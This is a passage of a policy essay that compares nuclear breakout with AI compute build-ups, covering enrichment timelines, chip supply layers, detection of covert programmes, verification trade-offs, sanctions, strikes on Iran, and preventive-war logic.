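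The deal limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years. It also limited the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, at no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235, for 15 years. A rough calculation shows how these limits produce a year. Engineers measure enrichment effort in *separative work units*. Enough uranium for one bomb, about 28 kilograms at 90 percent, takes roughly 5,400 units starting from natural uranium. Using the permitted stock reduces this to about 4,400. If each centrifuge supplies 0.9 units a year, then

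time needed = 4,400 / (5,060 × 0.9) = 0.97 years.

The United States left the deal in 2018. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits, and it later installed faster centrifuges and enriched uranium to 60 percent. Most of the work of reaching 90 percent comes at the beginning, when the machines have the most unwanted uranium to remove. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes only about 60 units for one bomb, around 1 percent of the effort needed to start from natural uranium. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges could do it in about five days, not counting the time to rearrange them. In 2023 an American official estimated that Iran would actually need about 12 days. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment.

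These times cover only the material, and building a usable weapon would take longer. They also show that a stockpile shortens the remaining build time. Two countries with identical centrifuges can be a year apart if one has already done most of the enrichment.

The 2015 nuclear deal left the lower layers of Iran's racing capability largely intact. Iran put some 13,000 surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of destroying them, and it kept its engineers. What those engineers learned about faster centrifuges after 2019 would remain useful even if Iran went back to every original limit.

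### The layers in AI

An AI build-up has several layers. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable chips. Training a new model requires chips, data centres, electricity, algorithms and people who know how to use them. The chips come from factories that depend on very specialized machines. The times below are approximate and reflect projects from 2024 to 2026.

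| Layer | Time to acquire or replace | Concentration of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hours to copy, months to train again | A few companies hold the best ones |
| Installed chips | Days or weeks to switch to a new use | Mostly large cloud and AI companies |
| Data centres and power | About four months to several years | Many builders, few makers of large turbines |
| Chip factories | Three to five years | One company makes most leading AI chips |
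| Lithography machines | Probably a decade or more from scratch | One company makes the most advanced type |
| Algorithms and people | Varies widely | Spread across companies and universities |

Companies can build data centres quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a site with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. Builders started work on a much larger site for OpenAI near Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and the first buildings were running by September 2025. Getting electricity often takes longer. Customers ordering large gas turbines in late 2025 faced waits until about 2029, so some companies have used smaller mobile generators.

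Chip factories take even longer to build, including for the most experienced builder. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. It announced a second in December 2022 and plans to start volume production there in 2027. TSMC already had the manufacturing process, the suppliers and engineers it could send from Taiwan, all of which a newcomer would lack.

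The tightest bottleneck in making advanced chips is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints their finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, at $200 million to $400 million each, and it makes about 60 a year. Their mirrors come from a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss. ASML started its programme in the late 1990s, and chipmakers first used the machines for volume production in 2019. A Chinese team reportedly had a prototype under test in 2025, with help from former ASML engineers, but had not made working chips with it by the end of that year. China already makes AI chips with older lithography machines.

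Because of this concentration, the same layer can have very different build times for different countries. A customer that ASML is allowed to supply waits for delivery, while a country under export controls has to develop the machine itself. Nuclear suppliers are less concentrated. The special steel and carbon fibre in centrifuges usually have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian source.

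The long times in the table mostly don't apply to how soon the United States or China could race today, since both already have large numbers of chips. They would apply if those chips wore out or an agreement removed them. Deleting the weights of the leading private models would cause an even shorter delay. It would set everyone back by months, because the best openly published models are about six to eight months behind. AI also differs from uranium because researchers use today's models to develop their successors, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help to enrich more.

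### When one layer goes

If the United States and Russia destroyed every warhead in reserve, neither could add hundreds within weeks, and both would have more time to react. They could still compete by making new warheads. The United States has the larger reserve, but Russia appears to have much more production capacity. Destroying the reserves would therefore remove an American advantage and leave the two countries competing on production, where Russia appears stronger. A deal that treated both stockpiles equally could have quite unequal effects, and each side would want to know how it would fare in a production race before it signed.

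AI has the same problem with the advantages reversed. If the United States and China both gave up their installed chips, they would compete over chip factories and lithography machines instead, and most of the leading suppliers of these are in American partner countries. China would have good reason to refuse unless the agreement also limited the factories. Even without factories, the rivals could still compete over designs, algorithms and experts to prepare for production to resume.

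Disarmament eventually leaves nothing to remove except what people know. Schelling writes that if a world without nuclear weapons means one without mobilization bases, "there can be no such world". The United States had no such base in 1940 and built one during a war, while it was still inventing the weapon. A disarmed state would have to rebuild the plants and recover some lost skills, but it would know from the start that the project could succeed.

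This means a large industrial state in an emergency could probably build its first few nuclear weapons in less than five years, however thorough the disarmament. A large arsenal would take longer. Removing nuclear plants and materials may therefore not delay a state much beyond the 36 months in the invented example, and a state that had hidden some plutonium could be much faster. The delay may be longer for advanced chips, because nobody has yet developed the best lithography machines in less than about two decades. A country trying to repeat ASML's work might take less time, because it would know which approach had succeeded and could hire people who had worked on it.

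## Whether a build-up would be seen early enough

A factory takes years to build, and for most of that time outsiders could see signs of it if they looked. But a government can have a photograph of a plant for years without knowing what the plant is, or know what it is and still not treat it as a reason to act. The detection delay ends only when the build-up has left a sign, an intelligence service has interpreted it correctly, and a government has accepted that interpretation as a reason to respond.

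Syria began building a secret reactor around 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images by 2006 but couldn't tell what it was for. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside, which left little doubt that it was a reactor. Israel's government accepted this as grounds for action and bombed the site that September. President George W. Bush had declined to attack because American agencies had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had low confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. If the detection delay lasts until a government accepts the evidence as grounds for action, it was about six years for Israel. The United States had much the same evidence, but its delay had not ended before the strike.

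### Four hidden programmes

The dates below are approximate. The delay runs from the start of the work until outsiders understood what it was, so it leaves out any time a government then spent deciding whether to act.

| Programme | Work began | Outsiders understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | Mid-1991 | 9 years |
| Iran's plant at Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | By August 2002 | 2 years or less |
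| Syria's reactor | 2001 | Early 2007 | 6 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | Late 1989 | 16 years |

Iraq had not made enough material for a bomb after nine years, so the discovery came in time. But it required Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, a defector and inspectors with wartime powers. Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors had regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha to check Iraq's declared fuel, while Iraqi scientists did some of the secret work elsewhere on the site.

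Natanz is the best case for the forum claim. An Iranian exile group named the site publicly in August 2002, before the plant could produce anything, and Iran did not run its first full set of linked centrifuges there until 2006. The delay in detection looks short partly because it is counted from the start of construction. The large plant stayed hidden for at most two years, but Iran's centrifuge research had begun in the mid-1980s and stayed hidden for about 17.

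A strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. By then it employed tens of thousands of people, and it was far too late to stop the Soviet Union from acquiring the capability. The programme was also hard to identify from outside because the same fermenter can make vaccines, beer or a biological agent.

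Lists like this include only programmes that somebody eventually exposed. Formal inspection has a better record, though that record also omits any violations nobody discovered. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest widely used systems for inspecting civilian nuclear material, superpower arsenals and nuclear tests have had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Their weaker predecessors, including an earlier IAEA system that concentrated on declared sites, missed major violations.

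Intelligence services have also reported weapons programmes that didn't exist. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet American agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that it was still pursuing them. The agencies relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden so much before, including a programme they missed in the 1980s, that a lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them.

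### What outsiders can see of an AI build-up

Large data centres are hard to miss. 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellite images, power records, suppliers' paperwork and human sources can point to a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images and public information with inspections of suspected sites.

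Smaller sites are harder to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that outsiders can mostly detect a site of 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide it. In one test, software that identifies data centres in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. If a state is deliberately hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They note that their 10,000 figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

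Whether 10,000 H100s is small enough depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. The same monitoring could therefore be nearly useless under the lowest limit but more than adequate under the highest.

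Tracing chip purchases is another way to detect a build-up. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million, or 5 percent, untraced. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more optimistic. It estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of existing chips under a future agreement to search for them jointly. The group calculates that a project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

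Assuming the same world total, 1.5 percent is about 300,000 chips. If a hidden project's speed were proportional to its chips, a project with a million chips would take about three years instead of ten. I therefore think the ten-year estimate depends heavily on how well the initial search goes.

Smuggling is a reason for caution about that search. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Even the low figure is close to the whole hidden remainder in the optimistic estimate. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from satellites, since they may sit in large, ordinary data centres, but the sellers' records no longer show where they are. Public information is also thinnest for China. In early 2025 Epoch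 AI's database covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, but only about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

Chip factories are much easier to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for leading AI chips infeasible today, because it would be too large and complex to conceal. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Premise 2 would therefore look strong for two rivals that had given up both their chips and their factories. The weak point would be chips that one of them had never declared, much like hidden plutonium after nuclear disarmament.

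Photographs can't reveal improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites reports that the release surprised leading developers and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ideas for monitoring research itself, but ranks them by informal judgement rather than any record of use.

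A data centre training a forbidden model also looks the same from outside as one serving customers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside data centres could make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed. That seems plausible if the inspectors know about the data centre and its owner lets them in.

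### Why states refuse to be watched

Coe and Vaynman's main subject is why owners often don't. In their model, one state decides in each period whether to arm in secret. The effort costs it *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Let S be the value that an agreement creates for the two states together, compared with its collapse, and let G be what the cheater would gain by becoming newly armed instead of facing punishment. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, an agreement can hold if

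[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the other state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it.

The average build time is 1/λ periods, so an effort with a 10 percent chance of success per period takes ten periods on average. If S is 10, G is 60 and *k* is 1, the other state then needs a 44 percent chance of detecting that effort in each period. If the average build time doubles to 20 periods and nothing else changes, it needs only a 16 percent chance. A longer build time therefore lets a state manage with weaker monitoring, as the forum claim requires.

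If monitoring did not harm the watched state, the two states could always find a level of it that supported a deal, even if arming was fast and the response slow. With perfect monitoring, cheating would only return both states to where they would have been without an agreement, so neither would lose by trying one. But inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as a base's weak points or how loyal its officers are. If they learn enough, the watching state may prefer to attack or build weapons instead of keeping the deal. Monitoring therefore has a minimum, set by the need to deter cheating, and a maximum, set by the watched state's safety. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, there is no deal. Gan's model of an AI pause also has a maximum, but it comes from the expense of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman treat as negligible.

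Iraq arguably obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War mainly because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and less to protect weapons. The most successful naval agreements between the world wars covered large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements similarly covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

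An agreement may work better if it limits factories rather than weapons. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, whereas weapons work could happen quickly at many military bases, so checking for it would require far more intrusive inspections. This favours limits on the capacity to race, at least where the plants are civilian, since inspecting a weapons factory could expose other secrets.

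AI data centres fall somewhere between the two. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an American-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. The same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking a training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are, which would be useful to a rival planning a race.

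Daley compares this with the failure to agree on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would have to be inspected on site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and, as Daley points out, neither came from seismology.

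To see why the difference mattered, suppose there are 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors visit some of them at random.

| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Chance of visiting at least one, with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 percent | 14 percent |
| 10 | 50 percent | 81 percent |

A government that feared a long series of tests would have good reason to hold out for seven inspections. One that couldn't tolerate a single secret test would find seven nearly as bad as three. Scientists can estimate the chance of detection, but they can't determine which of these fears a government should plan for.

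Daley expects the same quarrel over AI and thinks better technology could make it worse. Software that detects forbidden training more reliably can also extract more secrets from the same data. The watched state then releases less, doubts grow, and domestic opponents of the agreement demand more access. Daley's partial remedy is to design monitoring so that the watched state can verify exactly what information leaves the building. Nobody has yet shown that this works across a whole agreement against a capable government.

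Political change might ease the deadlock. In a later book, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty that follows a change of leaders or social unrest can lead states that had expected deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

### When most alarms are false

Inspectors in Coe and Vaynman's model can miss a build-up but never report one that isn't there. Real monitoring produces both kinds of error, and if cheating is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber true ones.

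Suppose a rival starts a secret build-up in 2 percent of years. Monitoring detects 90 percent of real build-ups, but it also raises an alarm in 5 percent of honest years. The 90 percent is roughly the IAEA's target for significant diversions of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), and is probably generous for a secret plant that no inspector has ever visited. The other two figures are invented. Over 1,000 such years, the results would be:

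| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Secret build-up (20 years) | 18 | 2 |
| Honest (980 years) | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 percent, are real, even though the monitor seems 90 percent reliable. If both sides are honest for 20 years, each still has a 64 percent chance of facing at least one false accusation.

A second, independent check with the same error rates would confirm about 16 of the real build-ups and only two or three of the false alarms, so a confirmed alarm would be right 87 percent of the time. But requiring both checks would mean missing 19 percent of real build-ups instead of 10 percent. The second check also takes time, and even a long build time leaves enough for it only if the first evidence comes early.

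The checks also have to be independent of each other. Much of the American case in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants relied on one Iraqi exile in Germany, who had made the story up. More reports from him would have made the claim seem more certain without providing any new evidence.

A government may act without waiting for a second look if it is afraid enough of missing a build-up. If the chance that the build-up is real is 27 percent, acting at once is better than doing nothing when an unanswered build-up would do more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a mistaken response. Many governments would probably consider a rival's decisive lead more harmful than that. AI Frontiers' essay on observability gives a hypothetical example from AI, in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud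 service. Each side also has a reason to act first if it expects the other to act on thin evidence.

Monitoring smaller sites would produce more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With the same 5 percent error rate, a search of 1,000 large sites would wrongly flag about 50, which inspectors could perhaps visit, while a search of 20,000 smaller sites would wrongly flag about 1,000.

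### When a stop is seen late

A false alarm might start a race that both sides would rather end. To end it, each side has to learn that the other has stopped, and this news can also arrive late.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms, which could also be states, developing a dangerous technology. Each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Further development may cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and this danger ends only when both have stopped. A firm that stops can't start again.

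If each of two firms sees immediately when the other stops, development never passes the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If the rival takes time to notice, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, even though both firms would prefer to stop together.

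In the simplest version of the model, this happens when the news arrives at a rate below

rα / (λ − α + β),

where *r* is the discount rate, λ is now the rate of disaster, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its income, and β is how fast its rival's progress reduces it. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values of 0.1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the limit is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 time units. That is very lenient, since disaster would end the race after one unit on average. Racing on is so hopeless that even a small chance of the rival noticing and stopping makes it worth stopping first. If the disaster rate fell to 0.6, the longest tolerable delay would shrink to seven units. A less frightening technology needs faster news.

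Even when news arrives faster than this rate, the race doesn't end at once, because each firm would still prefer to stop second. If monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

Halving a long detection delay could do harm if the two firms distrust each other deeply. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. With the same illustrative values, both firms stopping at once is a possible equilibrium if a stop takes more than about 2.3 time units to detect. With a shorter delay, that equilibrium disappears. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither stops without it and both race until disaster. Only when the delay falls below about 0.56 is a firm better off stopping first, because a willing rival would follow quickly. The harmful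 range of delays disappears once each firm puts the chance that its rival would stop at about 12 percent or more.

The assumption that a stop is permanent fits two states poorly if they keep their factories and trained workers, since either could stop, let the other confirm it, and start again the next month. Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost too much for a firm to return within the period that matters. Between states, the assumption would be closest to true if stopping meant dismantling the plants, because a state would then need the whole build time again to return to the race.

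## Answering a build-up with sanctions or strikes

A government with good evidence of a secret build-up still has to respond. In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in an article, "After Detection—What?", that the risk of exposure is not enough to deter cheating, because a state will cheat if it thinks it can discourage, get round or absorb the other side's reaction. Iklé had set out the problem in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, and later ran the US government's arms control agency.

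*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes Iklé's distinction between two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures bring back the military situation that existed before the agreement. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé expected restorative measures to deter poorly, because a cheater who faces nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

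In Gan's model, the formula (T − C) / (T − R) gives how likely a response must be to deter cheating. If the response leaves the cheater as well off as restraint did, the payoff from getting caught, R, equals the payoff from restraint, C, and only a certain response deters. With Gan's numbers, a response that leaves the cheater 0.1 worse off than restraint must have an 88 percent chance of coming, compared with 32 percent for one that leaves it 1.5 worse off. Restorative measures can still hurt a cheater that valued the agreement, because the cheater loses the agreement too.

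Punishment also burdens the country that imposes it. Iklé thought a state would have to accept both higher defence spending and the risk of a fiercer arms competition, and doubted that many would. The injured government might care more about other policies, and people around the world would soon lose interest.

### Germany after Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and an air force, and confined arms production to approved factories. The victors had forcibly removed much of Germany's ability to race. They also had inspectors in the country and much stronger armies, yet the treaty did not hold, which suggests that detection was not the main difficulty.

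The Allied inspectors met constant obstruction and reported it. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German army was working secretly with the Soviet Union, and a former chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, denounced the arrangement in parliament. The inspectors left the following month anyway, because Britain and France wanted better relations with Germany. German pilots kept training at a Soviet airfield until 1933.

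In March 1935 Hitler's government announced that it had an air force and would raise an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy jointly condemned this in April, but in June Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 percent the size of the British one. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, a border region demilitarized by the Treaty of Versailles, and France did not move against them. Hitler offered new non-aggression pacts the same day, a move close to what Iklé meant by discouraging a reaction.

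France had enforced the treaty once before, in 1923, when it occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over unpaid reparations. The occupation was costly and left France isolated from Britain, and later French governments were reluctant to act alone. By 1936 many people in Britain thought the treaty had been too harsh. French generals overestimated the German force and told ministers that expelling it might require a general mobilization.

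The other side saw the build-up and had the strength to stop it, but it never decided to act, so its response time was longer than Germany's build time. Part of the reason is that Versailles disarmed only one side, which gave Germans a grievance and made some of the treaty's enforcers doubt that they were in the right. That may not apply to the forum claim, which concerns two rivals that both hold back.

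### How long sanctions take, and how often they work

Iran's nuclear programme shows how slowly sanctions can work even after early detection.

| Event | Date | Months after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| An exile group names the Natanz plant | August 2002 | 0 |
| The UN imposes its first sanctions | December 2006 | 52 |
| A European oil embargo takes full effect | July 2012 | 119 |
| Iran accepts interim limits | November 2013 | 135 |

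In those 11 years Iran went from no working enrichment plant to about 19,000 installed centrifuges. Sanctions probably helped bring about the 2015 deal, but they came far too late to stop Iran from acquiring the capability. The 24 months allowed for sanctions in the invented example therefore look optimistic.

Pressure can work much faster on a friendly state than on an adversary. South Korea gave up buying a French plant for extracting plutonium in January 1976, after about a year of American pressure. Within months of a senior scientist's defection to the United States in January 1988, Taiwan agreed to close a research reactor. Both depended on the United States for their defence, so they had a great deal to lose.

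Researchers disagree widely about how often sanctions succeed. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 115 cases of economic sanctions, imposed for many different reasons, and counted 40 as at least partial successes. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted only five.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt nuclear programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. Governments that depend on the United States expect sanctions to hurt, so they don't start programmes. This leaves sanctions to be imposed on the isolated governments they hurt least, which makes the policy look less effective than it is. Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book found the case for the role of American sanctions convincing.

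This makes the forum claim more plausible than the Iranian timetable suggests, because the claim needs sanctions to deter a build-up, not necessarily to stop one. But the effect is strongest on states that depend on the country threatening sanctions. Neither Russia nor China relies on the United States for its defence, and both could retaliate economically. A ban on selling specialized machines may do more against such a rival, since it can slow construction without persuading the rival to stop.

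Competing interests can also lead a state to abandon sanctions. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its secret enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against it. By 1981 the United States had agreed to a new $3.2 billion aid package, and Pakistan went on to build the bomb. In agreements with many members, cheating may threaten only a few of the countries whose help sanctions require. Roberts gives the example of Middle Eastern states that showed little interest in North Korea's violations.

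Finally, the target has to believe that it won't be punished if it complies. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the United States had undermined its threats by punishing adversaries that limited their nuclear programmes. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and NATO helped overthrow its leader in 2011. Iran accepted limits in 2015, and the United States restored sanctions in 2018. In the deterrence formula, a state that expects punishment either way puts a lower value on restraint (C). If C falls from 2.5 to 1.5, the required chance of a timely answer rises from 32 to 77 percent.

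### What strikes have achieved

Strikes are quicker than sanctions and don't need the target's cooperation. Governments have considered bombing nuclear programmes far more often than they have done it, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Four attacks show how much the results can vary.

| Attack | Estimated delay | What survived | Motive to build a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
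| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | No agreed figure | Scientists and some reactor fuel | Grew |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | No known attempt to rebuild | Little that outsiders know of | No sign that it grew |
| Iran, June 2025 | About six months | Enriched uranium, some centrifuges, many engineers | Probably grew |
| Iran, from February 2026 | None further by May | Much the same | Probably grew again |

Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before it started running, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and inspectors were monitoring it. In *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer finds that the attack started a covert weapons programme but forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. That programme included the uranium enrichment that outsiders failed to understand for nine years. The reactor's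 unused fuel also survived, and in 1990 Iraq began a crash effort to turn reactor fuel into a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* therefore concludes that the raid achieved its immediate aim but was arguably a failure for Israel's longer-term security.

The Syrian strike came closer to what the forum commenter had in mind. Israel struck about six months after obtaining photographs from inside the building. By then, American officials thought the reactor was nearly ready to run. Syria cleared the wreckage within weeks and made no known attempt to replace the reactor before the Assad government fell in December 2024. It had relied on North Korea for the design and much of the equipment, so it could not easily start again alone. Israel kept silent about the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's leaders not to retaliate.

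These cases fit a pattern that Braut-Hegghammer proposes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A state at an early stage of a nuclear program may find rebuilding too expensive, or find that nobody will sell it the parts. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and it has officials and scientists with a stake in continuing. The 2011 brief warned that an attack on Iran might speed up its pursuit of a bomb.

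### Iran since June 2025

Before the attacks of June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and added roughly six months to the build time. A first American assessment had put the setback at only a few months and found that the underground part of the Fordow plant was still standing, the Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*.

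The first two months of the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 did not change the estimate. American forces mostly attacked conventional military targets, although Israel hit several nuclear sites. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst quoted by Ynet, thought Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The killing of Iranian scientists may have set the programme back more than the official estimates suggest. David Albright, a former inspector, points out that bombs can destroy practical know-how, if not knowledge.

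The estimate measures how long Iran would need after deciding to build, so it doesn't predict when Iran will have a bomb. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no sign of repair or rebuilding at the bombed sites, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By then, about 16 months had passed without any known Iranian bomb, much longer than the physical setback. Fear of another attack may explain some of the extra delay. Iran may also not have decided to build, or it may be working somewhere satellites can't see.

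Nobody outside Iran can tell which, because the strikes also ended most inspections. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. In November 2026 they still could not locate or verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They also had concerns about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that they had never inspected. Their only recent access was a September visit to the Bushehr power station. Their agency referred Iran to the Security Council that same month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

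The strikes therefore probably lengthened the detection delay as well as the build time. If Iran could now hide the start of a breakout for six months longer than before, its enemies would have gained no warning time. Iran says inspections can't resume until the United States lifts its military threat, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran also accuses its attackers of using inspections as cover for strikes, and Iraq once had a similar fear.

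Iran has adapted to being a target. American officials say it moved centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, a heavily fortified underground complex, and Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that it sent ground forces to guard a fortified site against commandos. A rival that relies on bombing would therefore have to strike before the equipment is too deep or too scattered to hit, which may happen before a plant is finished.

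Iran's motive to build a bomb has probably grown, though the evidence is indirect. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, was killed in the first days of the 2026 war. Calls for a bomb had already increased after each attack in 2025 (Salem and Gharagozlou, 2026, *Cornered and wounded, will Iran now go for a nuclear bomb?*). American agencies believe that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, wants a bomb more than his father did, and that the killing strengthened Iran's ambitions. But much of their information about Mojtaba's views predates the war, and in July they saw no move to restart enrichment or weapons work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. By November the newspaper was reporting, in *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear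 weapons*, that support for a bomb had spread well beyond Mojtaba.

The attacks have not produced a settlement either. In July, American analysts thought further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position and described the two countries as stuck between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). American forces were still bombing Iranian military sites in mid-November.

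### Why the threat of a strike can cause a war

A *preventive war* is fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger. It can seem puzzling, because both sides could save lives and money by agreeing in advance on what the war would decide. In an influential 1995 paper, the political scientist James Fearon explained preventive war as a *commitment problem*. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

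Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100. They settle peacefully in proportion to their chances of winning a war, and a war costs each of them 10. A would have a 70 percent chance of winning today. If B completes a build-up, A's chance falls to 30 percent.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B holds back | 70 | 30 |
| A attacks before B has finished building | 60 | 20 |
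| B finishes building | 30 | 70 |

Both would rather keep the present 70–30 division than fight. But if B starts to build, A will attack, because 60 is better than the 30 it would get once B had armed. B can promise to accept 30 even after it has armed, but A has no reason to believe it. If B knows that A will detect the work and attack, it is better off not building, so the threat of a strike supports restraint, consistent with the forum claim.

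With the same numbers, A may also attack when it is unsure whether B is building in secret. If A puts the chance at *r*, waiting is worth 70 − 40*r* on average, so attacking is better whenever *r* is above 25 percent. In the earlier example of a monitor that seemed 90 percent reliable, only 27 percent of alarms were real, yet A would attack on the first one. This is the danger that Debs and Monteiro identify, and even a state that has kept its word can be attacked. B's best protection would be to prove that it isn't building, which is harder if inspectors might also help A choose targets.

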